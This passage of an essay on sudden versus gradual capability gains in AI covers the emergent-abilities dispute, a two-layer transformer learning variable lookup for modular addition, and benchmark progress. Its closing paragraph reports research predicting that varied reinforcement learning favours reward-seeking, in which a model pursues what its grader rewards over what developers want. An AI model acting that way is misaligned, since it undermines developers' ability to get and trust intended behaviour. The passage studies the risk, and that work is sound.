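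Learning a missing skill produces a much sharper jump. If nine skills each work 99% of the time and the tenth never works, the system always fails. If it then learns the tenth skill equally well, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Tests of the whole task could not predict this jump, because the score stays at zero while the other nine skills improve.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same arithmetic underlies a long argument about whether large models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues documented abilities that large models had and smaller ones seemed to lack. Schaeffer and colleagues responded in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps may come from how researchers score the models' answers.

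The ten skills in the table could be the digits of a ten-digit answer to an addition problem. In the same models, the score would then rise from 11% to 60% on a test that accepts only fully correct answers, and from 80% to 95% on a test that counts correct digits. Both scores are accurate. Someone who needs the right total cares about the strict score, while a forecaster would learn more from the lenient one, which rises earlier.

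Scoring can't explain every jump. In grokking, the loss on unseen examples drops suddenly, even though loss gives partial credit for a higher probability on the right answer. The loss also shows when induction heads form. An average can improve smoothly even when the underlying skills don't, as Michaud and colleagues showed with 500 subtasks. Minniti and colleagues cite Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden.

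Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right, and whether a score rises sharply or smoothly doesn't reveal the mechanism. The dispute mostly compares models of different sizes, whereas the compact-core argument concerns what might happen while one model is training. A developer could see an ability appear between two generations of models even if it would have grown gradually within a single training run.

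### Parts that start to work together

*Assign and Add* gives a small, well-understood case in which general parts combine. Exoo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, with problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19". Here the network has to find the value of b and then add 19. The task resembles the made-up variable example in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, but the researchers could examine the whole network.

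The network learned plain sums within about 5,000 training steps but still couldn't reliably look up variables. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, its attention learned to find the number that belonged to each variable, and accuracy on problems with variables rose sharply. The addition block had already formed, so the network only had to pass it the right numbers.

Exoo and colleagues withheld about 30% of all number pairs from training in every form. For example, if 1 + 3 was missing, so was "c = 1, c + 3". After training, the network solved 99.4% of these withheld problems. It also solved 99.6% of problems in which a variable stood in a position it had never occupied in training. It gained the second ability later, in a separate jump between steps 14,500 and 16,000. By then the network had learned to look up one variable it had previously handled badly.

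This sudden gain across a whole class of problems came from connecting an addition block and a lookup mechanism rather than from finding one core. It supports the idea that a model with many general parts could improve abruptly when it learns to use them together. But the network needed practice at combining the two mechanisms. It generalized to sums of two variables only when such problems were at least about a fifth as common in training as plain sums.

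Wang and colleagues found a similar limit in their network for chaining facts, which applied its general rule only to facts that had already appeared in combinations during training. If a model must learn to combine each pair of mechanisms separately, progress should be slow and uneven, because 100 mechanisms form 4,950 pairs. If it instead learns one general way to route information between mechanisms, each new mechanism could immediately become useful in many tasks.

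A general routing ability of this kind may be the closest thing to a compact core that interpretability researchers could look for in a language model. Claude can use the same concepts for many kinds of question, but this is only modest evidence of such an ability, because swapping the concepts often failed to change the answer as predicted. Researchers could test for the ability by checking whether a model can use a newly learned mechanism on tasks that never used it in training, and whether the same heads or features carry the information each time.

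### Fast progress and varied training

AI systems have recently improved very quickly on work that takes many steps. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a benchmark that gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a more than sixteenfold rise in 13 months.

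The scores show how fast performance rose, but not what caused the rise. If every project needed ten independent and equally reliable skills, improving each skill from 69% to 92% would be enough to produce it (0.69¹⁰ ≈ 2.5%, 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%). A new core of general reasoning, better tools or more time on each project could also produce it. The index compares finished products that different companies trained in different ways, so it can't show whether anything changed abruptly during a training run. Anthropic's table also includes two other models at about 21%, so the rise looks less like a single leap, though still very fast.

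Mechanisms that work across many tasks may become more common as developers train models on more varied tasks. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) gives a mathematical account of why traits spread during reinforcement learning, and predicts that more varied training with the same total computing power favours strategies that work across environments. In a simplified case, if a model divides its training equally among 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in at most 1% of attempts, while a strategy that works in every environment can earn reward in all of them.

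The prediction agrees with the results from Li and Webb's small networks, which switched from token statistics to abstract roles when trained on more rules. It also gives some support to Soares's claim that many different tasks push a system towards the same lessons. It doesn't imply that those lessons form a single core, or that a model will learn them suddenly.

Van der Weij and colleagues expect varied training to favour reward-seeking, among other strategies. A reward-seeking model tries to find out what its grader rewards in each environment, which may differ from what its developers want. Soares worries that nothing pulls a system's goals towards the intended ones as strongly as training pulls it towards competence. If van der Weij and colleagues are right, varied training could pull goals in an unintended direction, and it could do so gradually.
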